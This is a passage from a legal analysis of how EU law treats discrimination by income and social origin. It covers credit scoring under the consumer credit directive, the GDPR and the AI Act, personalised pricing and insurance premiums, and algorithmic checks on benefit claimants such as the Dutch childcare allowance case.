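It is also unclear whether Article 6 covers interest rates. Its first paragraph concerns the conditions for being "granted" credit, which fits a minimum income requirement better than an interest rate. But the article also protects people when they "conclude or hold" a credit agreement, and a very high rate can exclude someone as effectively as a refusal. If courts read the article narrowly, a bank could accept Marta and charge her 8.5% because of her district without having to justify the rate under this article.

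"Place of residence" could be the most useful ground for an applicant refused credit because of her postcode. It is probably meant mainly to stop lenders from rejecting people who live in another member state, but the wording does not limit it to that. She could therefore argue that the article covers her directly, without having to prove that the postcode is a proxy for ethnic origin or wealth.

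### Income checks and forbidden data

Article 18 of Directive 2023/2225 requires a lender to assess thoroughly, and in the consumer's interest, whether she can repay. Under Article 18(3), the lender must use relevant and accurate information on her income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. Article 18(6) allows it to lend only if she is likely to meet her obligations. EU law thus requires lenders to turn some people away because they have too little money. This protects people from debts they cannot pay, but it also means a ban on all distinctions by income could not work in lending.

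The same provision bars lenders from using information from social networks or the special categories of data in EU data protection law, such as health or ethnic origin. Article 18(11) prevents them from relying only on credit history. None of these rules mentions postcodes or phone models, so the legality of using them depends on whether they count as relevant information on someone's "financial and economic circumstances". The recitals also mention a consumer's "propensity" to repay, which a lender could cite to justify using behavioural data.

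The table shows how the directive is likely to apply to different types of data. Apart from the explicit bans and requirements, its entries are predictions rather than settled law.

| Data | What it shows the lender | Likely position under Directive 2023/2225 |
|---|---|---|
| Income and expenses | What the applicant can pay each month | Required: Art. 18(3) |
| Past arrears | Whether she paid earlier debts | Allowed, but credit history may not be the only basis: Art. 18(11) |
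| Job title | Partly job security, partly class | Arguable, and weaker if the lender already knows her contract and pay |
| Postcode | The average record of her neighbours | Doubtful: says little about her own finances, and Art. 6 names place of residence |
| Phone model | A rough sign of wealth | Doubtful: hard to describe as financial information |
| Parents' occupation | Family background | Social origin under Art. 6, with little prospect of justification |
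| Social network data | Friends, interests and habits | Banned: Art. 18(3) |

Svea Ekonomi did not look at the man's income or expenses in 2015. If it assessed a loan covered by the directive the same way today, it would breach Article 18, whether or not the method was discriminatory.

The German furniture shop could be outside these rules. Article 2 exempts sellers who let customers pay later without interest or other charges, apart from limited late fees, provided that no third party supplies the credit. The exemption applies only if the customer must pay within 50 days, or within 14 days if the seller is a large online business. Under this directive, a large online shop may therefore still use customers' phone models to decide who gets an invoice payable in 14 days.

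When a lender uses automated processing, Article 18(8) lets the consumer ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give her own view, and have both the assessment and the decision reviewed. She could use the review, for example, to show the lender two years of rent receipts. The lender must also tell her about a rejection without delay and, where relevant, refer her to debt advice. The lender does not have to change its decision, and even a good assessment does not give her a right to a loan.

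### National transposition

Member states had to adopt their national rules by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026, according to the financial regulation blog Regulation Tomorrow (2023) and EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023). Most governments missed the first deadline, and in January 2026 the Commission sent warning letters to 23 of the 27 member states, including Germany, Austria, Finland and Sweden (CNA, *EU infringements against Cyprus on tax and consumer credit agreements*).

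By 1 October, 16 states still had not notified the Commission of full transposition. Jornal Económico's *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal e outros 15 membros* (2026) lists them as Bulgaria, Czechia, Estonia, Ireland, Spain, France, Croatia, Cyprus, Latvia, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania and Slovenia. The Commission gave them two months to comply, after which it can take them to the Court of Justice and ask for fines. A listed state may have passed some of the rules, so a borrower has to check the national legislation.

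The new rules took effect on time in some countries. Austria passed a new consumer credit act, the Verbraucherkreditgesetz 2026. In *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026), the country's retail association, the Handelsverband, welcomes the protection against excessive debt but warns of high administrative costs and less freedom in how people pay. Demokraatti's *Velaksi ostaminen muuttui nyt* (2026) reports that lenders in Finland must now generally check a buyer's ability to pay even for credit without interest or fees. But in Spain, the new safeguards for borrowers were not yet in force in early October, according to Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar el crédito al consumo* (2026).

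Borrowers in a state that has missed the deadline for transposing the directive are in a weak position, because a directive does not apply directly between private parties. If Marta lived in such a state, she could ask the court to interpret existing national law in line with Article 6, as far as the wording of that law allows. If that failed, she could sue the state for the loss its delay had caused her, although a lawsuit is a lot of effort for a €3,000 loan.

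She might also invoke the Charter itself. Directive 2023/2225 governs discrimination in consumer credit, so her claim, unlike that of the Danish childminder Kaltoft, would fall within the scope of EU law. She would still have to persuade the Court of Justice to extend *Egenberger* from religion to social origin or property.

### Basic bank accounts

An older, similar ban covers bank accounts. Article 15 of the Payment Accounts Directive (2014/92) prohibits banks from discriminating by nationality, place of residence or any other ground in Article 21 of the Charter when a consumer legally resident in the EU applies for or uses a payment account. Unlike Article 6 of the credit directive, Article 15 has no general exception for objective criteria. The conditions for holding a basic account must be "in no way discriminatory".

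The difference makes sense, since a bank that lends money can lose it, while a basic account without an overdraft carries little of that risk. Article 16 goes further and gives consumers legally resident in the EU, including people with no fixed address, a right to a basic account. Banks can refuse in some cases, for example if opening the account would breach anti-money-laundering rules. For people on low incomes, this right is more useful than the ban on discrimination because they only have to show that they qualify for an account, without comparing themselves with a richer customer or explaining why the bank refused them.

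There is no comparable right to a loan, and one would conflict with lenders' duty to refuse people who are unlikely to repay. The two directives can still interact, because Marta needs an account to receive her wages and repay a loan, and she can show a lender its transactions as a record of regular payments.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives borrowers rights that do not depend on a protected ground. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. For years, credit bureaus argued that the article did not apply to them because they only calculated scores and the banks made the decisions.

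The Court of Justice rejected that argument in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) in December 2023. After a lender refused a woman credit, she asked SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, what data it held on her and how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that borrowers would otherwise lack protection, because the bureau would have made no decision and the bank could not explain the score.

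Whether a bank draws strongly on a score is a question of fact. If its employees almost always refuse people below 560 points, the score in effect determines the outcome. Article 22 may not apply to the bureau if the employees also study bank statements and regularly accept people with low scores. The Court did not specify how often employees must depart from the score.

Article 22 of the GDPR allows automated decisions where a contract requires them, where EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or where the person explicitly consents. In the first and third cases, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 18(8) of the credit directive is wider in one respect, because it applies whenever the assessment involves automated processing, even if a bank employee approves each result.

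*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, concerned the explanation people can demand of an automated credit check. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because such a check had found her a poor risk. She asked Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, how it had reached that result. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to learn, in a form she could understand, which of her data the company had used and how. A complex formula would not be enough, but the company could instead tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against her right to an explanation.

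Such an explanation could give Marta evidence she lacks. If the bank had to tell her that the same application from another district would have scored 42 points higher, she would know which criterion to challenge under Article 6 of the credit directive. The explanation would not cover other applicants, so she would still lack the group statistics that an indirect discrimination claim normally needs.

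The GDPR protects income less strongly than some other personal data. Article 9 lists special categories of data that companies may process only under strict conditions. These include ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade union membership, health, sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. Income, occupation, education and address are not on the list. A bank still needs a lawful reason to use them and may use only the data it needs, but assessing a loan application is normally reason enough to ask about income.

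Financial records can nevertheless reveal the sensitive data listed in Article 9 of the GDPR. A German payslip may show church tax, and a bank statement may show union fees or payments to a clinic. In a Lithuanian case from 2022 (C-184/20), the Court of Justice held that Article 9 can also cover data that reveal sensitive information indirectly. A lender that must check Marta's expenses therefore needs to see how much she spends without letting the places she spends it affect her credit score.

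### The AI Act's duties for credit scoring

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. The classification also covers mortgage lending, which Directive 2023/2225 leaves out. A model that learned its weights from old loan records will usually count as an AI system, but a points table that bank employees drew up by hand probably will not. Lenders will probably dispute the status of simple statistical models that fall between the two.

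The AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must manage risks, check its data, document the system, keep it accurate and design it so that people can oversee it. A bank that deploys the system must assign competent staff to supervise it. Before first using it, the bank must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27, identifying the groups the system is likely to affect and the harm it could do to them. The bank could reasonably be expected to include people on low incomes among those groups.

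These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, part of a package known as Omnibus VII, postponed them to 2 December 2027. *Crackdown on EU law breaches intensifies as nearly 2,000 cases pursued* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Commission lists the AI part of the package as already in force. Even after December 2027, the duties will generally apply to a private bank's older system only if its design changes significantly. Until the duties apply, Marta has to rely on the credit directive, the GDPR and equality law.

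Once the duties apply, she will have a right under Article 86 to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects her, where other EU law does not already provide one. She will also be able to complain to the authority that supervises the system, which for banks will normally be a financial regulator. Her complaint could also be a matter for the data protection authority and the equality body. The European Commission concludes in its 2026 report that such bodies need better ways to work together on algorithmic discrimination.

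### Whether the bias checks cover class

Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers to examine their data for possible biases and to take measures against those they find. It covers only biases likely to affect health and safety, to have "a negative impact on fundamental rights", or to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits.

If Article 10 of the AI Act covered only bias likely to lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law, a provider could generally ignore socio-economic bias, because the equality directives do not prohibit it. Consumer credit is now an exception, because Article 6 of Directive 2023/2225 prohibits unjustified discrimination by social origin and property. Bias of that kind therefore falls under Article 10 even on this narrow reading.

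Mortgages are a harder case because no EU directive prohibits mortgage lenders from discriminating by social origin. The check would therefore have to rest on Article 10's reference to fundamental rights. The Charter treats freedom from discrimination because of social origin as a fundamental right, and the word "or" suggests that this part of Article 10 adds something to the ban on unlawful discrimination. A provider could argue that the Charter has no effect on a private mortgage that EU equality law does not govern. The broader reading fits the text better, but no court has ruled on it.

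The Act also does not define bias. Suppose a model predicts that 8% of borrowers in poor districts will default, but only 5% do. The break-even rate for a 5% risk is 6.3%, so the bank overcharges each borrower by about €65 on a €3,000 loan. Almost anyone would call that bias. If 8% really do default, the prediction is accurate on average, and the provider may say there is nothing to correct. Borrowers in those districts would still pay more than people elsewhere with the same income and payment record.

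Even the first kind of error can be difficult to find. A bank knows whether the people it accepted repaid, but not whether those it refused would have. If it refuses nearly everyone from a district, it collects almost no evidence that could prove it wrong. Article 10 requires providers to pay particular attention to systems whose results influence their future data, as they do in lending. One remedy is to accept a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off and see how many repay, although the duty to lend only to people likely to repay limits how far below the cut-off a bank can go.

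Testing for class bias is in one respect easier than testing for ethnic bias, because lenders already hold applicants' incomes and addresses, which are not special-category data. Social origin is harder to test for, since few banks know what an applicant's parents did for a living, and asking everyone would create data that lenders should not use.

Checks on protected groups alone can miss such differences. Roy and Papadopoulos trained a model on *Adult*, a widely used US census dataset, to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and adjusted it to treat men and women similarly within each occupation. Using capital gains as a rough measure of wealth, they then compared the top 5% of people with everyone else. The model gave a favourable result to 89.8% of the wealthy men and 85.9% of the wealthy women, but only 23.7% of the other men and 21.9% of the other women.

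The test was about income rather than repayment. People with large capital gains tend to have high incomes, so a loan model might show a much smaller gap. But an audit that compared only men with women would have found differences of two to four percentage points and missed a gap of more than 60 points.

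## Personalised prices and insurance premiums

No general rule of EU law forbids a shop or car insurer from charging people more because they are poor. A personalised price is one that a business sets for a person or group using data about them, and it can make people on low incomes better or worse off. Since November 2026 lenders have had to justify distinctions by social origin or property, but no such duty applies to the price of a washing machine or car insurance. A customer who objects to such a price has to connect it with ethnic origin or sex, or rely on consumer law, which mostly requires sellers to disclose what they are doing.

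### How a seller works out different prices

To find its most profitable price, a seller needs to know its cost and how customers react when the price changes. Economists measure that reaction by price sensitivity, written e, which is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. The most profitable price is then:

price = cost × e/(e−1)

The formula comes from comparing the gain and loss from a small price rise. If the seller raises its price by 1%, it earns 1% more on every item it still sells, but it loses e% of its sales and the margin between price and cost on each of them. At the most profitable price, the gain equals the loss, so price = e × (price − cost). Solving for the price gives the formula, which works only if e is above 1, because otherwise the seller would gain from every further increase.

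Suppose an item costs the seller €10, whoever buys it. Customers with a price sensitivity of 5 should pay €12.50, and customers with a price sensitivity of 2 should pay €20.

Poverty can raise or lower e. People with little money often compare prices carefully or go without, so a seller may offer them a discount, as cinemas do for students. But people react less to price when they have few alternatives. Marta, for example, has no car. If a seller can tell that she has no practical way to reach a discount store, it can charge her €20, although she has less money than the drivers who pay €12.50.

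*Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) describes an online store in the United States that charged more in the countryside than in large cities, where customers could easily go to a competitor. Americans in the countryside are on average poorer than those in large cities, so poorer people paid more on average, though the store probably did not intend this.

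Without knowing anyone's income, a seller can try different prices in different districts and keep the higher price wherever people go on buying. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine a shop that charges users of a certain web browser extra because it has noticed that they are less attentive to prices.

### The case for charging different prices

Economists often defend charging customers different prices because doing so can bring in people whom a single price would exclude. In *Personalised Pricing in the Digital Era*, a paper for the OECD, Gonzaga (2018) argues that personalised pricing can benefit "low-end consumers who would otherwise be underserved".

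Suppose 100 well-off customers would pay up to €30 for an item that costs the seller €10, and 100 poor customers would pay up to €15. With a single price, the seller makes a profit of €2,000 by charging €30 and €1,000 by charging €15. It therefore charges €30, and the poor customers don't buy the item. If it can charge each group a different price, it also sells to the poor customers at €15 and makes another €500. The well-off customers pay the same as before.

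The result changes if the poorer customers have few alternatives. Suppose each item costs the seller €10. 300 customers have cars and will pay no more than €14, because a discount store sells the item at that price. Another 100 have no car and would pay up to €20. With a single price, the seller makes a profit of €1,600 at €14 but only €1,000 at €20, so it charges everyone €14. With two prices, its profit rises to €2,200. It sells no more items, and the extra €600 comes entirely from the people without cars.

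The consultancy Oxera calls these two effects output expansion and welfare appropriation, and says the result for consumers depends on the market's characteristics. Gonzaga also accepts that personalised pricing can leave consumers as a whole worse off, and that secret or deceptive methods can damage trust.

The European consumer organisation BEUC replied to the economists' case in *Personalised Pricing in the Digital Era* (2018). BEUC objected that a firm can personalise prices only by constantly monitoring its customers and building detailed profiles of them, which most people distrust. This objection applies even when a poor customer gets the lower price. It is weaker against discounts that people request, such as a reduced museum ticket for the unemployed, because the museum needs to see only one document.

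The defence therefore holds in some markets but not in others. A seller that can measure price sensitivity has the same commercial reason to give the discount in the first example as to add the surcharge in the second.

### Pricing by expected cost

Insurers also charge different people different prices, but mainly because they expect some customers to cost more. If a driver has a 5% chance of making a claim in a year and the average claim is €4,000, the insurer expects to pay out €200. For a driver with an 8% chance, it expects to pay out €320. It adds its running costs and a profit margin to both amounts.

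Under this method, poor people get no discount for being poor and may well pay more, for instance if they live where car theft is more common.

Dutch car insurers charged extra if a customer's house number included a letter, as in 4A or 20C. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius cite the case, which the Dutch consumer organisation Consumentbond reported in 2017, as an example of how a seemingly harmless characteristic can reinforce social inequality. Such numbers often belong to flats in divided buildings. Their residents may have to park in the street more often, which would be a reason to expect more damage. But the surcharge also applies to residents who rent a garage, and insurers can ask customers directly where they park at night.

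Insurers can combine the two kinds of pricing by using the expected cost of claims as the cost in the formula. Suppose two drivers each have expected claims of €400 a year. One compares offers every year and has a price sensitivity of 10, so the insurer's most profitable price for her is about €444. The other always renews and has a sensitivity of 5, so he pays €500 for the same risk.

A review completed by Ireland's central bank in 2021 found that customers who had stayed with an insurer for nine years or more paid on average 14% more for car insurance, and 32% more for home insurance, than equivalent customers renewing for the first time. Since July 2022, Irish rules have stopped insurers from raising car and home premiums merely because a customer keeps renewing. These rules protect loyal customers whether they are rich or poor, without requiring them to prove discrimination.

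### Test-Achats and unisex premiums

Sex is the one characteristic that EU law specifically bars insurers from using to set premiums. Article 5(1) of Directive 2004/113, on sex discrimination in goods and services, requires unisex premiums. Article 5(2) let member states make an exception if sex was a determining factor in assessing risk and accurate statistics supported the difference. Belgium used this exception for life insurance. The consumer association Test-Achats and two individuals challenged the Belgian law, and Belgium's Constitutional Court asked the Court of Justice whether the exception was valid.

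In *Test-Achats* (C-236/09), decided in March 2011, the Court struck down the exception that let member states allow different insurance premiums for men and women, with effect from 21 December 2012. It did not dispute the statistics behind those differences. It reasoned that the directive aimed at unisex premiums and treated men and women as comparable, so letting states keep the exception indefinitely conflicted with the Charter's articles on discrimination and on equality between women and men.

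Such a ban moves costs from one group to the other. Suppose an insurer expects to pay out €900 a year for each young man and €600 for each young woman, and insures equal numbers of each. A unisex premium of €750 would cover the claims, so the men would save €150 and the women would pay €150 more.

A poor customer cannot use the same reasoning against a premium based on her income or occupation. The Court held the EU to an aim it had set in the directive, and no directive sets the aim of equal premiums for rich and poor. Insurers may also keep using risk factors that correlate with sex. The European Commission's guidelines on the judgment give the example of engine size, which insurers could still use even if men drive more powerful cars. An insurer that can no longer use sex may give more weight to occupation.

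The judgment did not end the practice everywhere either. Alessandro Fabris and colleagues audited Italian car insurers in 2021, mainly by collecting quotes from a price comparison website for invented drivers who differed in only one respect. Both sex and place of birth directly affected the quotes. In extreme cases, a driver born in Laos would pay €1,000 more than an otherwise identical driver born in Milan. Drivers born in certain Italian cities also paid more.

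The difference by sex is the easiest of these to challenge. Someone born in Laos would have a harder case, because the Court of Justice held in *Jyske Finans* that country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin. A driver charged a higher premium because he was born in a poorer Italian city would have even more trouble finding a protected ground.

### How common personalised prices are in the EU

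In insurance, individual prices are normal. In online retail, researchers have looked for them repeatedly and found few.

The largest official test is the European Commission's *Consumer market study on online market segmentation through personalised pricing/offers* (2018). In 2017, test shoppers visited 160 websites selling televisions, sports shoes, hotel rooms or airline tickets in eight countries. They compared the offers they saw when a website could use data about them with those they saw when it could not. For identical products, the price differed in only 6% of cases. The median difference was less than 1.6%, or less than €8 on a €500 television.

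Other tests had similar results. An OECD (2018) document lists official investigations in the United Kingdom and France that found no personalised prices. It also describes an experiment that used 66 invented user profiles to check 25 airlines twice a day for three weeks. A study for the German justice ministry compared prices at leading online shops over three months, varying factors such as device, location and browsing history. According to *German study finds no evidence of personalised pricing* (2021), the researchers saw some differences between hotel prices on computers and on mobile devices, but overall the statistics did not confirm personalised pricing. The variations they found were mostly marginal and were usually targeted discounts.

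The Commission reviewed the evidence again in its 2024 assessment of consumer law. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission described the evidence as "still emerging" and noted that neither its 2018 study nor a 2022 study had found consistent and systematic personalised pricing.

All these audits can miss personalised prices, because a tester with a new profile has no history as a customer and so gives a shop little from which to estimate her price sensitivity. A shop can also show everyone the same price and email each customer a different voucher, as Zuiderveen Borgesius points out. The Commission warned that its own price findings should be treated with care because the technology was developing quickly and was hard to detect.

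Customers believe they see different prices much more often. In a survey by Ipsos (2025), between 35% and 48% of respondents, depending on how easily they managed their finances, reported prices that differed from what others got for the same thing at the same time. But people cannot easily tell a personalised price from an offer for new customers or members, so the survey is better evidence of what customers suspect than of what shops do.

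Websites personalise the order of their offers much more often than the prices. In the Commission's study, 61% of sites personalised the order, including 92% of those selling airline tickets. Changing the order can affect what people spend in much the same way as changing the prices. Zuiderveen Borgesius mentions a travel site that showed Apple users more expensive hotels than it showed PC users, although there is no evidence that Apple users paid more for the same room. A site could likewise show Marta only washing machines with costly payment plans, and a test that compared prices for identical machines would not detect this.

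On this evidence, personalised prices for identical goods are probably uncommon in EU online shops, and the differences are usually small. The audits provide less evidence about large shops whose customers log in, and most of their price checks are at least five years old.

### Prices under the equality directives

The Racial Equality Directive and Directive 2004/113 both apply to the price of a product or an insurance policy, because price is one of the terms on which a business offers goods and services. But a customer who pays more because of her income, browser or house number can challenge the price under these directives only by showing that it indirectly discriminates by ethnic origin or sex.

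The American tutoring company Princeton Review charged different prices in different neighbourhoods, and Zuiderveen Borgesius reports that customers in areas with many residents of Asian descent paid more. He presumes that the company wanted higher profits and did not intend to discriminate. In the EU, the customers could still ask the company to justify its pricing.

Suppose a shop has 1,000 female and 1,000 male customers, and charges €20 to people it believes have no car and €12.50 to everyone else. If 300 of the women and 200 of the men pay the higher price, women pay €14.75 on average and men €14. The 300 women could bring a claim based on sex, arguing that the scheme puts women at a particular disadvantage, although a court might find the difference too small. The 200 men who pay €20 would have no claim based on sex, like the poor men whom the letting company refused.

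A seller's reason for charging a higher price affects how well it can defend that price. A car insurer can use claims records to show that its surcharge reflects risk, and a shop can show that delivery to remote villages costs more. A shop that charges more because its customers have nowhere else to go can only argue that it earns more money this way. The Court of Justice has not ruled on whether earning more money can be a legitimate aim in such a case. If the Court accepted that it can, sellers could justify almost any profitable surcharge, so there is a good case for rejecting the argument.

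### The duty to disclose a personalised price

EU consumer law covers personalised prices even when no protected ground is involved. Since May 2022, Article 6(1)(ea) of the Consumer Rights Directive (2011/83) has required online traders that personalise a price by automated decision-making to tell customers so before they buy. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)258* (2024) calls this an obligation "to alert consumers". The obligation does not apply to prices that change only with demand, such as a hotel room that costs everyone more in August.

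The trader does not have to say which data it used, whether the customer is paying more or less than others, or what the standard price is. Someone paying €12.50 and someone paying €20 could read the same notice. If the shop also had to show the price it charges customers it knows nothing about, Marta could see the surcharge, refuse it and ask for that price.

Experiments also suggest that such notices do little to help people recognise or understand personalised pricing. In the Commission's 2018 study, making the notice clearer hardly increased the share of participants who recognised the practice. The OECD's *The effects of online disclosure about personalised pricing on consumers* reports a laboratory experiment in which notices had only limited effects on people's ability to identify and understand it.

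The duty also has large gaps. The Consumer Rights Directive excludes residential lettings and most aspects of passenger transport, so Article 6(1)(ea) does not cover rents or airline tickets. Financial services have separate rules. Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit requires lenders to tell consumers when they use automated processing to personalise an offer. Since June 2026, a similar duty has applied to other financial services that consumers buy at a distance, but it does not apply where another EU law has its own rules on pre-contractual information. Insurance law has such rules, so car insurers probably still do not have to give the notice.

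The General Data Protection Regulation adds little for everyday purchases. As the law firm Osborne Clarke explains, its specific duty to disclose automated decisions applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which an extra €7.50 on a household item will rarely have.

### Unfair commercial practices and vulnerable customers

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005/29) prohibits traders from misleading or pressuring consumers, but it does not regulate how high a price may be. According to the Commission's 2021 guidance, traders may set their own prices as long as they properly inform consumers about them.

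A personalised price can still break these rules because of how the seller presents it. If a shop tells Marta it has found her its "best price" and charges her €7.50 more than her neighbour, it misleads her about a price advantage. A seller also breaks the law if it knowingly exploits a misfortune serious enough to impair her judgement, for instance by pressing an overpriced funeral on her the day after her mother's death. She could then claim a price reduction or compensation under national law.

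These rules are poorly suited to people who are vulnerable only because they are poor. The directive gives special protection to groups who are vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", and low income is not on that list. Marta may understand that €20 is a bad price and still have no other way to get the item.

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that exploit someone's vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation" by materially distorting their behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A system that finds people in severe debt and steers them into ruinous contracts could be banned under this rule. A surcharge on household goods almost certainly would not be, because the harm is too small and a high price does not in itself distort behaviour.

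The Act's list of high-risk systems covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. These systems will be subject to the same duties as credit scoring from December 2027. The list does not include car insurance, home insurance or retail prices. An insurer that sells both health and car policies will therefore have to check its health pricing model for bias under Article 10, but not its car pricing model. This gap matters to people on low incomes because many need a car to get to work, and every member state requires drivers to have liability insurance.

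### Prices that depend on where someone lives

Two EU laws restrict price differences based on residence, but both mainly protect people who buy from another member state. They do little for a customer who pays more than others in her own country because of her postcode.

Article 20 of the Services Directive (2006/123) requires member states to ensure that the general conditions for using a service do not discriminate by nationality or place of residence. Objective criteria can justify a difference, and the preamble gives competitors' prices as one example. A company may therefore charge more where it faces less competition, as the American store did in the countryside. The article belongs to a chapter on services between member states, so it is doubtful whether it covers price differences between two districts of the same town. The directive excludes financial services, including insurance.

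The Geo-blocking Regulation (2018/302) is stricter but narrower. A hotel in Spain may not charge a guest more for a room because she lives in Poland. The hotel can have Spanish and Polish websites with different prices, but must let her book through either on the same terms as local customers. The regulation does not apply to transactions that take place entirely within one member state, so it does not protect Marta if a shop in her own country charges more for a washing machine in her district. It also does not cover insurance.

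### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the first EU rule that would prohibit some personalised prices outright. The rule is part of the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. The consumer organisation BEUC had called for restrictions on personalised pricing, and for businesses to switch off personalised offers by default, in *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025).

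Article 13 goes less far. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would ban prices based on profiling that are "reasonably likely to cause harm", but only if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders would not have to collect further data to find out. The blog concludes that the ban is narrower than the headlines suggest. For example, Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that the proposal bars personalised pricing wherever it could hurt minors or vulnerable consumers, without mentioning the condition about what the trader knows.

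Whether the ban would help poor customers depends on who counts as vulnerable. The proposal's general test in Article 5(3) would cover disability, age and credulity, as well as any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable, but leave open whether the proposal protects consumers well enough against personalised prices.

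Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, argues that online vulnerability depends on the situation, and that financial pressure, exhaustion or loneliness can change how someone responds to a seller. If a court applied that view to Article 5(3), it might protect a man who lost his job last week and is searching in a panic for a cheap phone contract. The court would find it harder to protect Marta, who has lived on a low income for years and budgets carefully, because her problem is a lack of alternatives rather than impaired judgement.

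The knowledge requirement is an even bigger obstacle. A pricing model can charge more in Marta's district because people there keep buying, without anyone at the company recording that she is poor. The company could say it did not know she was vulnerable. It would also have a reason not to audit whom its model overcharges, since the audit might give it the knowledge that makes the price unlawful.

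Under the proposal, the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover in some cross-border cases. At the start of December 2026, neither the Parliament nor the Council had taken a position on it. Unlike the 2008 equality proposal, it follows the ordinary legislative procedure, so no single government can block it. If both institutions adopt it as it stands, it will apply 12 months after it enters into force.

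## Benefits, housing and other services allocated by algorithm

A benefits office can send its inspectors mainly to poor households without breaching the EU's equality directives, unless its selection method also disadvantages an ethnic group or, for some benefits, one sex. Dutch and French authorities have given higher risk scores to people with low incomes or on benefits. People challenging these scores have had to rely mostly on ethnic origin, data protection or national law. The AI Act now prohibits two practices that can particularly affect poor people, but neither ban covers worse treatment because of poverty itself.

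### Ranking people for help and scoring them for checks

Some public bodies use algorithms to rank people for a scarce service, such as social housing or a training course. Others score people who already receive a benefit and investigate those with the highest scores.

Poverty can help or harm an applicant in a ranking, depending on what the model predicts. A housing office that ranks by need moves a family in an overcrowded flat up the list, while a job centre that ranks by likely success may move the same family's parents down. Suppose the job centre has 100 training places, and the course raises the share of well-qualified people who find work from 70% to 80%, and the share of low-skilled people from 10% to 30%. If the centre picks the people most likely to succeed, it fills the course with well-qualified applicants and 80 find work, but 70 would have found it anyway, so the course adds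 10 jobs. Giving the places to low-skilled applicants would have added 20, although the course's success rate would have been 30% instead of 80%.

Austria's public employment service developed a model that sorted jobseekers into groups with high, medium and low prospects, and planned to concentrate its most expensive support on the medium group. In a version of the model published in 2018, being a woman lowered the score by 0.14 and being 50 or over lowered it by 0.70. Together, these reduced an older woman's predicted odds of finding work (the chance that she does divided by the chance that she does not) to about 43% of those of an otherwise identical man under 30. Austria's data protection authority stopped the system in August 2020, before its planned nationwide launch, and the dispute went to court.

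Marta could challenge a ranking like this for age discrimination if a job centre produced it, but not if a housing office did, because the Employment Equality Directive covers vocational guidance and training but not housing.

### Why checks fall on people with low incomes

To receive a means-tested benefit, people have to tell the authorities what they earn, whom they live with and what they pay in rent. The authorities hold no such file on people who don't need the benefit. Even an agency that chose files to check at random would therefore check mostly poor people.

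Claimants who must file more often also have more chances to make mistakes. Suppose everyone has a 3% chance of an error on each income form. Over two years, someone who files every three months has a 22% chance of at least one error, compared with 6% for someone who files once a year. A model would correctly rate the more frequent filer as riskier, although both are equally careful. Marta's hours change from month to month, so she would also find it harder than a salaried clerk to get each form right.

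The agency's choice of training data can make this worse. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 claimants, and 10% of the files in each contain errors. Inspectors check 400 files in the first district and 100 in the second, so they find 40 files with errors in the first and 10 in the second. If the agency treats every unchecked file as correct, its records show an error rate of 4% in the first district and 1% in the second. An agency using a model trained on those records would send even more inspectors to the first district.

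### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The Netherlands pays parents a childcare allowance that covers most of the cost for those on the lowest incomes. From 2013 the tax authority used a model trained on earlier checks to score applications by their risk of error, and staff examined those with the highest scores. A low income raised the score, and for several years being a non-Dutch national did too.

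Until 2019, the authority often reclaimed a whole year's allowance from parents who could not prove that they had paid their own share in full. A mother who had received €12,000 and mistakenly paid €400 too little of her share could owe all €12,000. Tens of thousands of parents suffered, and the government resigned over the resulting scandal in January 2021.

In December 2021, the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for processing nationality data unlawfully and in a discriminatory way; low income was not the reason for the fine.

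Dozens of parents complained to the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, the Dutch equality body, that the tax authority had treated them worse because of their foreign origin. The College notes that nearly half of the applicants whom the government had recognised as victims were born outside the Netherlands, but this figure does not show why officials investigated a particular parent. In its summary, *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?*, the College asks where individual parents could find concrete evidence that their origin had played a part.

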